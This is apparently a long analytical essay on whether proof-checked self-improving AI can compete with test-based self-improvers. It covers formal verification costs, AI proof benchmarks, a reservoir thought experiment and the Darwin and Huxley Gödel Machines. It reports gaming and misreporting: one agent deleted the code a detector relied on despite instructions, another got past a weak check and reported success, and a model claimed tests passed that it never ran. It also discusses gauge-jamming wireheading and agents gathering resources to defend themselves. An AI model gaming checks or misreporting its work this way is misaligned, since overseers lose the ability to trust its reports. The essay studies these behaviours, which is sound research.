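- A system is an AGI if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system can also solve it with some probability above zero.

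To prove the result for questions about whether programs halt, they construct a program, G, that asks the system whether G itself always halts. If the system answers yes, G runs forever. If the system gives any other answer, G stops at once. A safe system can't answer yes, because that answer would be false. Therefore G always stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines. The system can't give the correct answer even though a human can. (This simple version assumes that the system always gives an answer and does not act randomly, but the full proof drops both assumptions.)

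Another version of the result is about speed. For any time limit, there is a program that will not halt within the limit, and people who trust the system can show this in a few lines. The system itself must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost that long. With a limit of a trillion steps, it would need nearly a trillion steps to confirm what its users could see almost immediately.

Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the definition of safety, so that the system's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. Even then, if the system always finishes its calculations, there is a program that provably halts at least 99 per cent of the time but about which the system never gives an answer.

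These are worst cases, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a safe, trusted system could solve a vast number of other problems. People can extend the system to handle G, but the extended system will fail on a new version of G that refers to it. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that programs that refer to the system may not be far-fetched once systems are general enough. A Gödel machine does reason about programs that contain its own proof searcher.

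But the result gives a gambling rival no obvious advantage. The rival could solve the version of G that refers to the safe system, but not the version that refers to itself. If the rival guessed that this program would stop, the program would run forever, and if it guessed that it would run forever, the program would stop.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. He numbers all programs and writes φₓ for the function that program x computes. A safety property, P, is a set of acceptable functions. A rule for self-modification, Φ, turns each program x into a new program Φ(x). The programs for which the change makes no difference to safety are

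PRESERVE = {x : φₓ ∈ P if and only if φ_Φ(x) ∈ P}.

His theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x belongs to this set. It has three conditions. First, what the new program computes must depend only on what the old one computed. Second, a program that never produces output must count as unsafe both before and after the change. Third, the change must make at least one safe program unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of having the same safety status before and after the change.

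Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't support his conclusion that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. In his own example, a program is safe if it produces an output for every input, and the self-modification removes its output for every input except 0. Anyone who knows that a program is safe can therefore tell that the next version won't be. Membership of PRESERVE is undecidable here only because no algorithm can decide which programs were safe to begin with. A self-improver doesn't have to solve this general problem if it already has a proof about its present program and is looking for a proof about one particular successor.

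He does describe ways to escape the theorem. Designers can restrict a system to a fixed set of permitted changes, which reduces its capacity to improve. Or they can require the system to attach a proof to whatever it does, and to stop after each change until a checker has approved the new version. The checking stays fast, but the system has to wait, and it can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

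Another of his results is a bigger problem for unverified improvers. Suppose a tester runs each new version of a system on the inputs from 0 to t, and t increases by one every time the system changes. There is a sequence of versions that always behave correctly up to the current t and wrongly from t + 1 onwards, so every version passes its tests despite being unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that this is unlikely to happen by accident. He extends the result to all verifiers that finish in a finite time, arguing that they can inspect only finitely many inputs. But a proof can cover all inputs at once.

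### The time it takes to find a proof

Real computers have finite memories, so in principle one could settle any question about a particular closed machine by checking every state it can be in. This rarely helps in practice, because even a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. For real systems, the limit is usually how long it takes to find a shorter argument.

Writing proofs is the slow part, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Programs called proof assistants reduce every proof to small steps and pass these to a core program that checks them, which can be short enough for people to inspect. A proof of ten billion steps is then about as reliable as a proof of ten. It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof, so a verified improver could get its proofs from an untrusted system, including an unverified rival.

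For a long time the best evidence of how much proof slows development came from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware). In 2009 a team in Sydney finished proving that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group responsible, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 of them covered by the proof, and 600 lines of unverified assembly code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 27 per line of verified code. People wrote it by hand and a machine checked it. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming, and much new research and tool-building.

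That works out at 300 verified lines per person-year. Heiser (2026), who helped to develop seL4, notes that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. If effort grew in proportion to length, verifying 20 million lines would take about 67,000 person-years. This estimate is pessimistic, because a second project wouldn't have to repeat the research, but even a tenth of that effort would be far too much for a system competing against rivals that only run tests.

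### AI systems that write proofs

Language models have made this work much less laborious. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, compares results over time on DafnyBench, a set of programs in the verification language Dafny with some of the hints for the proof checker removed. A model has to restore enough hints for the checker to accept the program. The best success rate rose from about 68 per cent in the original study to about 89 per cent in tests of newer models. About 96 per cent of the programs were solved by at least one of the newer models.

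Restoring hints is easier than writing a program and its proof from a specification. The newer DafnyBench results come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which also tests this harder task. GPT-5, the best single model, solved 76.4 per cent of one set of tasks in Dafny but only 30.7 per cent of a set in Verus, a tool for the language Rust. It solved 38 per cent of 4,006 tasks in Lean. These models are now more than a year old, so the figures probably understate what is possible today.

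Other researchers have tried models on proofs that people had found laborious. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a language model proved 51.67 per cent of the theorems it attempted from the seL4 project, with up to 256 tries at each. An earlier system had proved 27.06 per cent of a different selection of seL4 theorems, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. On other verification projects, the newer system proved 53.88 per cent. *IsabeLLM* (2026) reports a success rate of 94.4 per cent on the lemmas (intermediate theorems) of a proof about a consensus protocol, which lets several computers agree on the same data.

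High success rates on separate theorems can be misleading, because a proof with one missing lemma proves nothing about the whole program, and because people had already divided these projects into lemmas, which is a large part of the work. *Vero* (2026), a test in which agents build whole verified software repositories, therefore counts only complete solutions. If a specification remains unproved, the code may be correct but lack a proof, or it may be wrong.

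*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (September 2026) gives evidence that agents can verify a whole system. Its two authors used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. The agents ran for 2,153 hours in total, but because up to eight sessions ran at once, the work took 1,272 hours of elapsed time, or 53 days. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including the rent for several virtual machines.

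The $3,000 and the 25 person-years are not directly comparable. The seL4 figure includes designing and writing the kernel, whereas xv6 already existed, and the two proofs establish different things. The $3,000 also excludes the two researchers' own time. They gave the agents 6,058 prompts, about one for every 21 minutes of agent work. Many prompts told an agent to finish a particular proof, but in others the researchers chose which abstraction to use or rejected one that an agent had proposed. Still, two people with a few thousand dollars of subscriptions completed a proof that would recently have needed a specialist team.

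Smaller programs can now be specified and verified quickly and cheaply. *SpecAgent* (October 2026) describes a system that writes specifications for C programs and helps verify them, taking about 28 minutes and 62 cents per program. The paper contrasts this with a manual project that took five months to specify and verify a parser for X.509 security certificates, though the parser was real-world software and not a benchmark program.

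Writing the right specification may become the main difficulty. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified, at a cost that the paper puts at 20 to 40 times less than before. In one program, the agent swapped two fields in the code that calculates an encryption key. The program passed every proof and completed its opening exchange with another program, but the first encrypted message failed. The proof was correct, but nobody had specified the order of the fields. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

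A self-improver could easily make the same kind of mistake. A test against an independent program revealed this one, so a verified improver may need to run tests as well as find proofs, which would slow it further.

### Whether the cost is falling fast enough

For ordinary programs of a few thousand lines, the effort that proofs require has almost certainly fallen faster than the programs have grown. A kernel for teaching is no bigger than it was ten years ago, and proofs about it now take far less effort. Larger systems are still out of reach. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as realistic targets for current or emerging AI tools, but regards projects of more than a million lines as a high-risk bet on much better AI. AI agents are also adding to the amount of code that would need verifying. GitHub, which hosts much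 of the world's software, began preparing for ten times its existing capacity in October 2025, and by February 2026 it had decided that it needed to design for thirty times.

In a competition between self-improvers, the absolute cost of a proof matters less than its cost relative to everything else that goes into a change. Let w be the time it takes to write and test a change, and v the extra time it takes to prove that the change works. If both systems make the same changes one after another, the verified improver is slower by a factor of (w + v)/w. Suppose that at first w is one hour and v is 20 hours:

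| | Writing and testing | Proving | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 hour | 20 hours | 21 times |
| Proving becomes 20 times faster | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 times |
| Writing and testing also become 20 times faster | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 21 times |

The same models that write proofs also write code, so the third row is a real possibility. Verified improvers gain on their rivals only if AI speeds up proving more than it speeds up programming and testing. That may well be happening with conventional software, because proving started much slower and a proof checker gives an AI system immediate, reliable feedback. But none of these projects measured the ratio of the two speedups.

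The ratio matters less when a change needs a lot of testing anyway. If a change requires a month of training and evaluation, an extra day for a proof slows the system by only about 3 per cent. But such changes usually produce new weights, and the projects that have reduced the work of proof all deal with precisely specified code. They provide no estimate of how much work it would take to prove that one large neural network is a better successor than another, because nobody has written down the theorem to be proved.

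## Why utility that depends on the physical world makes proof harder

It is easier to prove that a change is useful if its usefulness depends only on what happens inside a computer. If it also depends on rivers, power stations or other AI systems, the proof needs axioms about them, and those axioms can be false.

Suppose a self-improving AI that changes itself only after a proof manages a reservoir. It has to keep between 20 and 100 million litres of water in the reservoir, using as little electricity as possible. Its pumps can bring in up to 10 million litres a day from a river. A rival AI draws water from the same reservoir to cool its computers, and has never taken more than 8 million litres in a day.

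### Internal states, signals and the world

An agent's utility can depend on its own internal state, on a reward signal that it receives, or on the state of the world.

| What utility depends on | In the reservoir example | What a proof needs axioms about |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | How fast the agent calculates pump settings | The agent's hardware |
| Reward signal | A signal of 1 for each day the gauge reads between 20 and 100 | The hardware, and whatever makes the gauge send the signal |
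| World state | The days on which the reservoir really holds 20 to 100 million litres | The hardware, the gauge, the river, the pumps and the rival |

A Gödel machine typically adds up rewards that arrive as input, although Schmidhuber's notation also allows its utility to depend on the environment directly.

An agent that values a signal can score well by tampering with it. *Model-based Utility Functions* discusses a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagined an agent with a "delusion box" that lets it alter its own observations. They argue that a reward-maximising agent will use the box to give itself the highest possible reward constantly. The reservoir agent could do the same by jamming the gauge at 60 million litres. It might find the proof for this change first, because that proof needs axioms about a gauge and a wire but hardly any about the river.

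Hibbard's alternative is for the agent to learn a model of its environment and compute utility from the model. Let h be the agent's history of actions and observations, and let q be the most probable model given that history. Let z be a possible history of the model's hidden states, such as how much water the reservoir really held each day. Then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z).

The agent assigns a utility to each possible hidden history and averages these utilities, weighted by probability. Jamming the gauge doesn't raise the average, because the agent's model represents the jammed gauge as no longer connected to the water.

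In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent observes a true-or-false value and earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the value at the next step. The environment resets the value at random every four steps. If the agent keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages 0.875 per step. If it uses the delusion box, it can only guess, and averages 0.5. Hibbard doesn't present this as a proof about agents in general. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more general theorem, that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the state of the world apart from any delusion.

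World-state utility therefore removes the reason to jam the gauge, but it gives the agent more to prove. The designers have to describe "the water in the reservoir" before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in the model, or more than one thing. The model also changes as the agent learns. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that utility must then depend on the agent's entire history, so a proof about next year's utility has to allow for whatever the agent might learn before then.

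### Changing the code and changing the water

Suppose the agent takes 40 milliseconds to calculate each pump setting and finds a routine that takes 20. It can prove from the hardware axioms alone that both routines give the same answer for every input and that the new one is always faster. If it sends each answer to the pumps at the same moment as before, the reservoir will behave exactly as it would have with the old routine. The proof holds whatever the river and the rival do. This is enough for the relaxed version of Schmidhuber's target theorem, which requires only that a rewrite make things no worse.

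Hardware axioms are claims about the physical world too. Hibbard points out that physics isn't settled, so no constraint on what a physical agent will do can be proved. But engineers design chips to match a specification and can throw away the ones that don't, whereas nobody designed the rival to match the agent's axioms.

Now suppose the agent considers a different rewrite. Its present controller keeps the reservoir at 90 million litres. A new one would keep it at 50, which saves electricity because the pumps don't have to lift the water as high. The agent has four axioms about the world:

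- The pumps can add 10 million litres a day.
- The rival never draws more than 8 million litres a day.
- Nothing else adds or removes a significant amount of water.
- The gauge is accurate.

The agent can therefore always replace what the rival takes. The reservoir stays at about 50 million litres, well within the limits, and the electricity bill falls. The agent has proved that the rewrite is useful, so it switches.

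### When the rival makes an axiom false

A month later the rival redesigns itself, doubles its computing power and starts to draw 15 million litres a day. Even with the pumps at full power, the reservoir loses 5 million litres a day and falls below the limit after six days. The agent has spare pumps, but they take ten days to start. With the old controller, the agent would have had 14 days, which was enough time to start them.

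Every step of the proof was valid, but the rewrite left the agent worse off because the agent relied on the proof and gave up a margin it turned out to need. The axiom about the rival summarised the past reasonably well, but a self-improver's behaviour depends on its design, so an axiom about its future behaviour has to cover designs that don't exist yet. A rival that knew about the axiom might also violate it on purpose.

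A false axiom can do more damage than this. A Gödel machine can turn its own observations into theorems, so once a meter shows 15 million litres, the agent has a theorem that contradicts its axiom. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. The agent could then prove the target theorem for any rewrite, including one that empties the reservoir, so requiring a proof would no longer protect it from harmful rewrites.

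### Proving statements about expected utility

Schmidhuber says that formal proof makes sense even in an uncertain world, and that the designers just need to include axioms for probability and have the machine prove statements about expected utility. He adds that this also helps with contradictions, because a surprising observation doesn't contradict a theorem that it was unlikely.

For the reservoir, the agent could replace "the rival never draws more than 8" with a probability p that the rival upgrades in any given month. Suppose the new controller saves 2 a month in electricity and a breach costs 100. If the rival upgrades, the old controller leaves enough time to start the spare pumps and the new one doesn't. Each month until then, the new controller therefore changes expected utility by

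2 − 100p.

The rewrite is worthwhile if p is below 2 per cent. The agent doesn't know p, but its axioms specify a set M of possible environments. If p is at most 1 per cent in all of them, the agent can prove that the rewrite gains at least 1 a month. If M also includes an environment where p is 5 per cent, the agent can't prove this, because the rewrite would lose 3 a month in that environment.

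This is a good reply to the objection that proof requires certainty, but the theorem holds only for the environments in M. If p is 5 per cent and M only includes values up to 1 per cent, the agent will have a correct proof and still lose 3 a month. It can learn which environments in M fit its observations, but this doesn't lead it to consider one outside M. Schmidhuber allows the machine to revise its axioms, but the revisions he describes are theorems that already follow from the old axioms.

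The designers could make M very large, but then the agent could prove less. If M contained every possible environment, the agent could prove little beyond the benefit of changes like the faster routine.

They could instead give the agent a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment, so that it only has to prove things about the average over environments. One of Schmidhuber's suggestions is the Speed Prior, which assigns low probability to environments that are hard to compute. This seems risky when self-improvers compete, because an environment is hard to compute if it contains a rival that uses enormous computing power to redesign itself, so the agent would tend to underestimate the chance of facing such a rival.

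### When a better model leaves the goal undefined

An agent could try to avoid false axioms by improving its model of the world, but Tegmark argues that this can conflict with keeping its goal. In his example, an AI with the goal of saving souls discovers that souls don't exist.

Something similar could happen at the reservoir if the agent learns that the gravel underneath holds water, which seeps in and out. One dry summer, there are 15 million litres of open water and 10 million in the gravel. The agent is within its limits if the gravel counts as part of the reservoir, for a total of 25 million litres, and has failed otherwise. The original goal doesn't settle this, because whoever wrote it hadn't considered the gravel.

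De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. To translate the old utility function into the new model, he looks for a mapping in each direction that lets each model reproduce, as closely as possible, the other's predictions about what the agent's actions do and what its sensors show. Searches from random starting points found several solutions for his corridor, and he kept the best of ten runs. That solution maps the middle of the five new positions to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half.

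This method selects for accurate prediction, which may not be what the designers cared about. In the reservoir example, it would probably favour counting only open water, because that is what moves the gauge. If the town can also pump water from the gravel through wells, the better translation would count that water too.

An agent that requires proof can accept a new utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better by the old one, but the old one doesn't assign a value to water in gravel. So it can't prove that either translation is better unless somebody has given it a rule for translating as an axiom. If it rejects the new model to keep its goal clear, it will make worse predictions about the water than a rival that accepts the model. The designers could define the goal in purely physical terms, as the open water between stated coordinates. That goal would stay well defined,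 but the agent might meet it perfectly while the town ran short of water, or miss it while the town had enough.

Tegmark also suggests that an AI that understood itself well enough might find its goal banal and subvert it, much as people use contraceptives although evolution shaped them to reproduce. I find this less convincing for a Gödel machine, because it judges a rewrite by the utility function it has. People never had reproduction as their utility function. They wanted sex, food and company, and contraceptives let them pursue some of those wants more safely. The comparison fits trained systems better, because training can leave them with goals that differ from what it rewarded.

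### How the kind of utility affects competition

The machine that deletes its proof searcher to press a lever is an example of what Schmidhuber calls "becoming dumb". A reservoir agent that values only the signal could jam the gauge and then delete its pump controller and proof searcher, which it would no longer need. A rival could then easily displace it.

But the signal lasts only as long as the agent has power and nobody repairs the gauge. If the agent's axioms include the possibility that a rival might take its electricity, becoming dumb has a lower expected reward, and the agent has a reason to gather resources and defend itself, as Omohundro would predict. So an agent that values the signal is a weak competitor mainly when it doesn't foresee the threat. A false axiom that the power supply will never fail could keep it from doing so.

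An agent whose utility depends on the state of the world loses value when a rival takes water from the reservoir, so it has a reason to resist even if its own computer is safe. But it also has to spend resources on the reservoir throughout the contest. The rival can threaten to drain the reservoir unless the agent hands something over, which wouldn't work on an agent with a jammed gauge.

Requiring proof may also favour some goals over others. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine whose only task is to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as quickly as possible. Nearly everything that matters to this machine happens inside it, so it can justify many improvements from hardware axioms alone. A verified improver that cares about reservoirs or people has to prove more before each change that affects them. If all self-improvers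 required proof, those with goals about computation might well improve faster, at least until they needed more chips and electricity and so had to prove things about the outside world too.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes modelling the physical world explicitly. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. This guarantee could be, for example, a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

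Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. If the system controls the pumps that fill a reservoir, the verifier could prove that the system signals the pumps to start whenever the gauge reads below 50, but not that the water level will never fall below 20.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. The ranking runs from no model at all, through black-box simulators and expert-audited causal models, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. At the top are guarantees that need no model because they hold in every possible world, like the proof about the faster routine. One system can use strong models for its sensors and weaker ones for people.

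They don't expect anyone to predict people exactly, so the model can specify a set of things a person might do, and the verifier has to check all of them. The reservoir agent could treat its rival this way. Suppose the rival's pipe can carry at most 15 million litres a day. The agent could assume that the rival may take that much at any time, monitor the pipe, and start the spare pumps as soon as the rival takes more than 8 million. The reservoir could lose 50 million litres in the ten days before the pumps are running, so the agent has to keep at least 70 million litres in it.

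This proof would have remained valid after the rival's upgrade, but the agent would save less electricity than it had hoped. The proof relies on the size of a pipe, which is easier to check than a rival's intentions, although the rival could still invalidate it by laying a second pipe.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a risk of 0.1 per cent a day, this lower bound is 97 per cent for a month, 69 per cent for a year and under 3 per cent for ten years. The true probability may be higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But a Gödel machine has to reason about the rest of its lifetime, over which this bound keeps falling, and ε is itself an assumption about the world.

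### Critics of proofs about physical systems

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that bugs in the software wouldn't cause it to fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and the post cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

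The post expresses even more doubt about biology. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A model also needs data about the starting state of what it simulates, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

A commenter replied that the post attacks claims that Dalrymple and colleagues don't make. One of their proposals is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, and checking an order against a list of known sequences doesn't require simulating the human body. This seems right to me, but it also shows how much narrower a claim has to be before anyone can prove it, since a machine that can't make any pathogen on a list might still make a new one.

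Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs a model good enough for only one plan, whereas a verifier has to rule out every way a plan could cause harm. The verifier can at least reject any plan it doesn't understand. This helps with safety but is a disadvantage in a race, because a rival may go ahead with the rejected plans.

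*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, welcomes verified software tools but says that building only those, instead of generally capable AI, is uncompetitive. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, proposes to remove that competitive pressure by making AGI illegal unless it has quantitative safety bounds. As evidence that such bounds are feasible, it describes a neural network that learned to add. Software converted the network into a Python program, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly. But the proof needed no axioms about the physical world because it was only about numbers.

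Dalrymple also directed *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA says the original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA (2025) announced in November that it would no longer invest in specialised AI systems for this, because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected. It would instead expand its mathematical tools for the next generation of AI to use.

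Dalrymple no longer leads the programme. The second version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes tools that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work much faster and at a much larger scale. It still lists controlling physical systems as a possible application, but in 2026 ARIA expected to start with cybersecurity and microelectronics, where people designed most of what the axioms describe. The choice suggests that ARIA expects the first results where the world model is smallest, though it doesn't show that proofs about reservoirs or epidemics are impossible.

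### What tests leave out

A self-improver that relies on tests has no more information about its rival than one that relies on proofs. Suppose it tests the 50-million-litre controller for 90 days, during which the rival never draws more than 8 million litres a day, and the controller passes. If the rival then upgrades, the reservoir falls below the limit after six days, as it did for the agent with the proof.

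Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example about self-driving cars. If a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only under the same conditions. Once other drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the result may no longer hold. Even under the same conditions, a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds.

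Tests have an advantage when an axiom about present conditions is false. If the reservoir has an unknown leak, a trial will probably reveal it, but a proof that assumes there is no leak will not. However, a proof can cover a draw of 15 million litres before the rival has ever taken that much, if somebody thought to include that possibility.

Proofs and test results can also go out of date. If the agent needs 30 days to model its rival and find a proof, and the rival redesigns itself every ten days, each proof will describe a version of the rival that no longer exists. A 30-day trial has the same problem. But an agent that relies on tests can run a one-day trial instead and accept the extra risk, while an agent that requires proof can't change itself until the proof is complete.

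## What self-improvers that test instead of prove have achieved

A self-improver that relies on tests has three parts. One part does the work, such as fixing bugs. Another proposes changes to the first. The third, the gate, tests each changed version and keeps or rejects it. In the simplest design, the gate keeps any change that raises the test score. A Gödel machine has much the same parts, but its gate requires a proof.

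### Undoing changes that don't pay

Schmidhuber worked on a loop of this kind before he designed the Gödel machine. His success-story algorithm, from the mid-1990s, is for a learner that can't restart its life to compare two versions of itself fairly. The learner changes itself first and judges the change later. As Wang and colleagues describe it, at checkpoints the learner undoes any sequence of changes that hasn't been followed by faster reward.

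Suppose a learner makes change A after 100 hours and change B after 150. It earns a reward of 1 an hour before A, 1.5 between A and B, and 1.2 after B. At a checkpoint after 200 hours, its average hourly reward is 1.175 since the start, 1.35 since A and 1.2 since B. A change survives only if the average since that change is higher than the average since the previous surviving change, or since the start if there is none. The learner therefore keeps A and undoes B.

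This method needs no proof or separate tests, but it attributes whatever happens after a change to that change. If rewards rose after hour 100 only because the environment changed, A would be kept without having helped. The learner keeps measuring, so it can reverse the decision at a later checkpoint.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the loop to coding agents, which here are programs that let a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The machine rewrites these programs, often called scaffolds, but does not change the language model. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files.

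The agents worked on SWE-bench, where the task is to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Rewriting a scaffold is a coding task too, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher score will also be better at improving itself. Each iteration takes four steps:

1. The machine picks parents from an archive of earlier agents.
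2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The machine tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The new agent doesn't have to beat its parent. The archive keeps weaker agents because one of them may lead to a better agent later. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

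w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and the machine picks parents at random in proportion to these weights. An agent that solves 50 per cent and has four children gets 0.1. One that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27, so it is nearly three times as likely to become a parent.

Full tests are expensive, so every new agent first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, it then attempts another 140 if it has solved over 40 per cent of the tasks and ranks in the top two.

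After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. The best openly available, human-designed agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced solved 51 per cent of the same tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some of the improvements were ordinary, such as a tool that replaces one piece of text instead of a whole file. Others changed how the agent works, such as making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best.

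Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the machine with a component missing. The Polyglot scores in this table are for the smaller set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

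In the third row, the modifying agent never improved, but the score on SWE-bench still rose from 20 to 39 per cent, nearly two thirds of the full machine's gain. The rest may be due to agents getting better at modifying agents, but it may also be due to greater spending. The full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the runs in the third and fourth rows cost about $10,000 each. Three runs of the full machine on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably not due to chance.

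Only 51.3 per cent of the new agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench could still edit code. A system that rewrote itself in place, with that chance of still working after each rewrite, would survive five rewrites less than 4 per cent of the time. The Darwin Gödel Machine could tolerate this failure rate because it kept the parent agents in an archive and ran their children in isolated environments. Schmidhuber's machine has a single life and no such archive, which is why he wanted a proof before each change.

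The archive also helped by keeping agents that scored worse than their parents. Two of these were ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, and a rule that accepted only higher scores would have discarded them. A system that required proof that each change was a gain by itself would also have trouble with such steps, although a Gödel machine could accept one if it could prove that later gains would follow.

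The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5 per cent. On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold scored only about one point higher than the original with either of two Claude models.

The agents couldn't change the language model, the tests, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training code and train a new model, but they left this out because of the computing it would take.

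### An agent that defeated the check

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the machine to fix a fault in its own agents. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, but it had run none of them.

To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold record special markers whenever a tool really ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 by using real tools instead of imitating them.

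One agent scored 1.67 with honest methods, such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two rewrites in its line. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained. This kind of cheating was more frequent when agents could see the detection code, which was hidden from them in this experiment.

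Requiring a proof wouldn't alone have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's utility function had been the detector's score, removing the markers would have been a provable improvement, much like jamming the gauge at the reservoir.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's score to estimate how well its descendants will do. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, Wang and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.285) between this estimate and the best result among an agent's descendants.

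Their Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the results of an agent and all its descendants instead. Suppose each agent tries 20 tasks. Agent A solves 10, and its two children solve 4 and 6. Agent B solves 8, but its two children solve 12 and 13. A's family has solved 20 of 60 tasks and B's has solved 33 of 60, so the machine is more likely to build on B. Pooling raised the correlation to 0.778. The machine also decides after every task whether to continue testing or create a new agent, so it runs fewer tests on agents that keep failing.

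Wang and colleagues compared it with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with Robeyns and colleagues' Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). All three could make 800 task attempts and started from the same agent, which solved 40 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and 20.3 per cent of the Polyglot tasks.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Computing time | Polyglot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 CPU-hours |
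| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 CPU-hours | 27.1% | 2,385 CPU-hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 CPU-hours | 30.5% | 347 CPU-hours |

The SWE-bench scores differ by two tasks, 34 against 32, which could easily be chance. The saving in time is much larger. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, a stronger starting agent improved from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent.

The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing exactly how good an agent's descendants would turn out to be is enough to make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that tests are repeatable, that only the final agent matters, and that proofs use up none of the budget. A system that must prove its changes is at a disadvantage because proofs use resources. The last assumption removes that disadvantage, so the theorem doesn't help predict whether such a system would be outcompeted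 by one that tests.

### The successors of 2026

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept this search method but gave the agents more evidence to learn from. Earlier systems usually showed an agent one failed attempt. Their system can show an agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, to reveal a recurring weakness, or another agent's attempt at the same task. These attempts are already in the archive, so comparing them needs no extra tests.

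With the same budget of 200 task attempts and 24 rewrites, this new machine raised an agent's score on the 60 SWE-bench tasks from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the starting agent solved 50.8 per cent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent 77.9, and the new machine's agent 93.2. The Polyglot run took about 40 hours on eight H100 chips.

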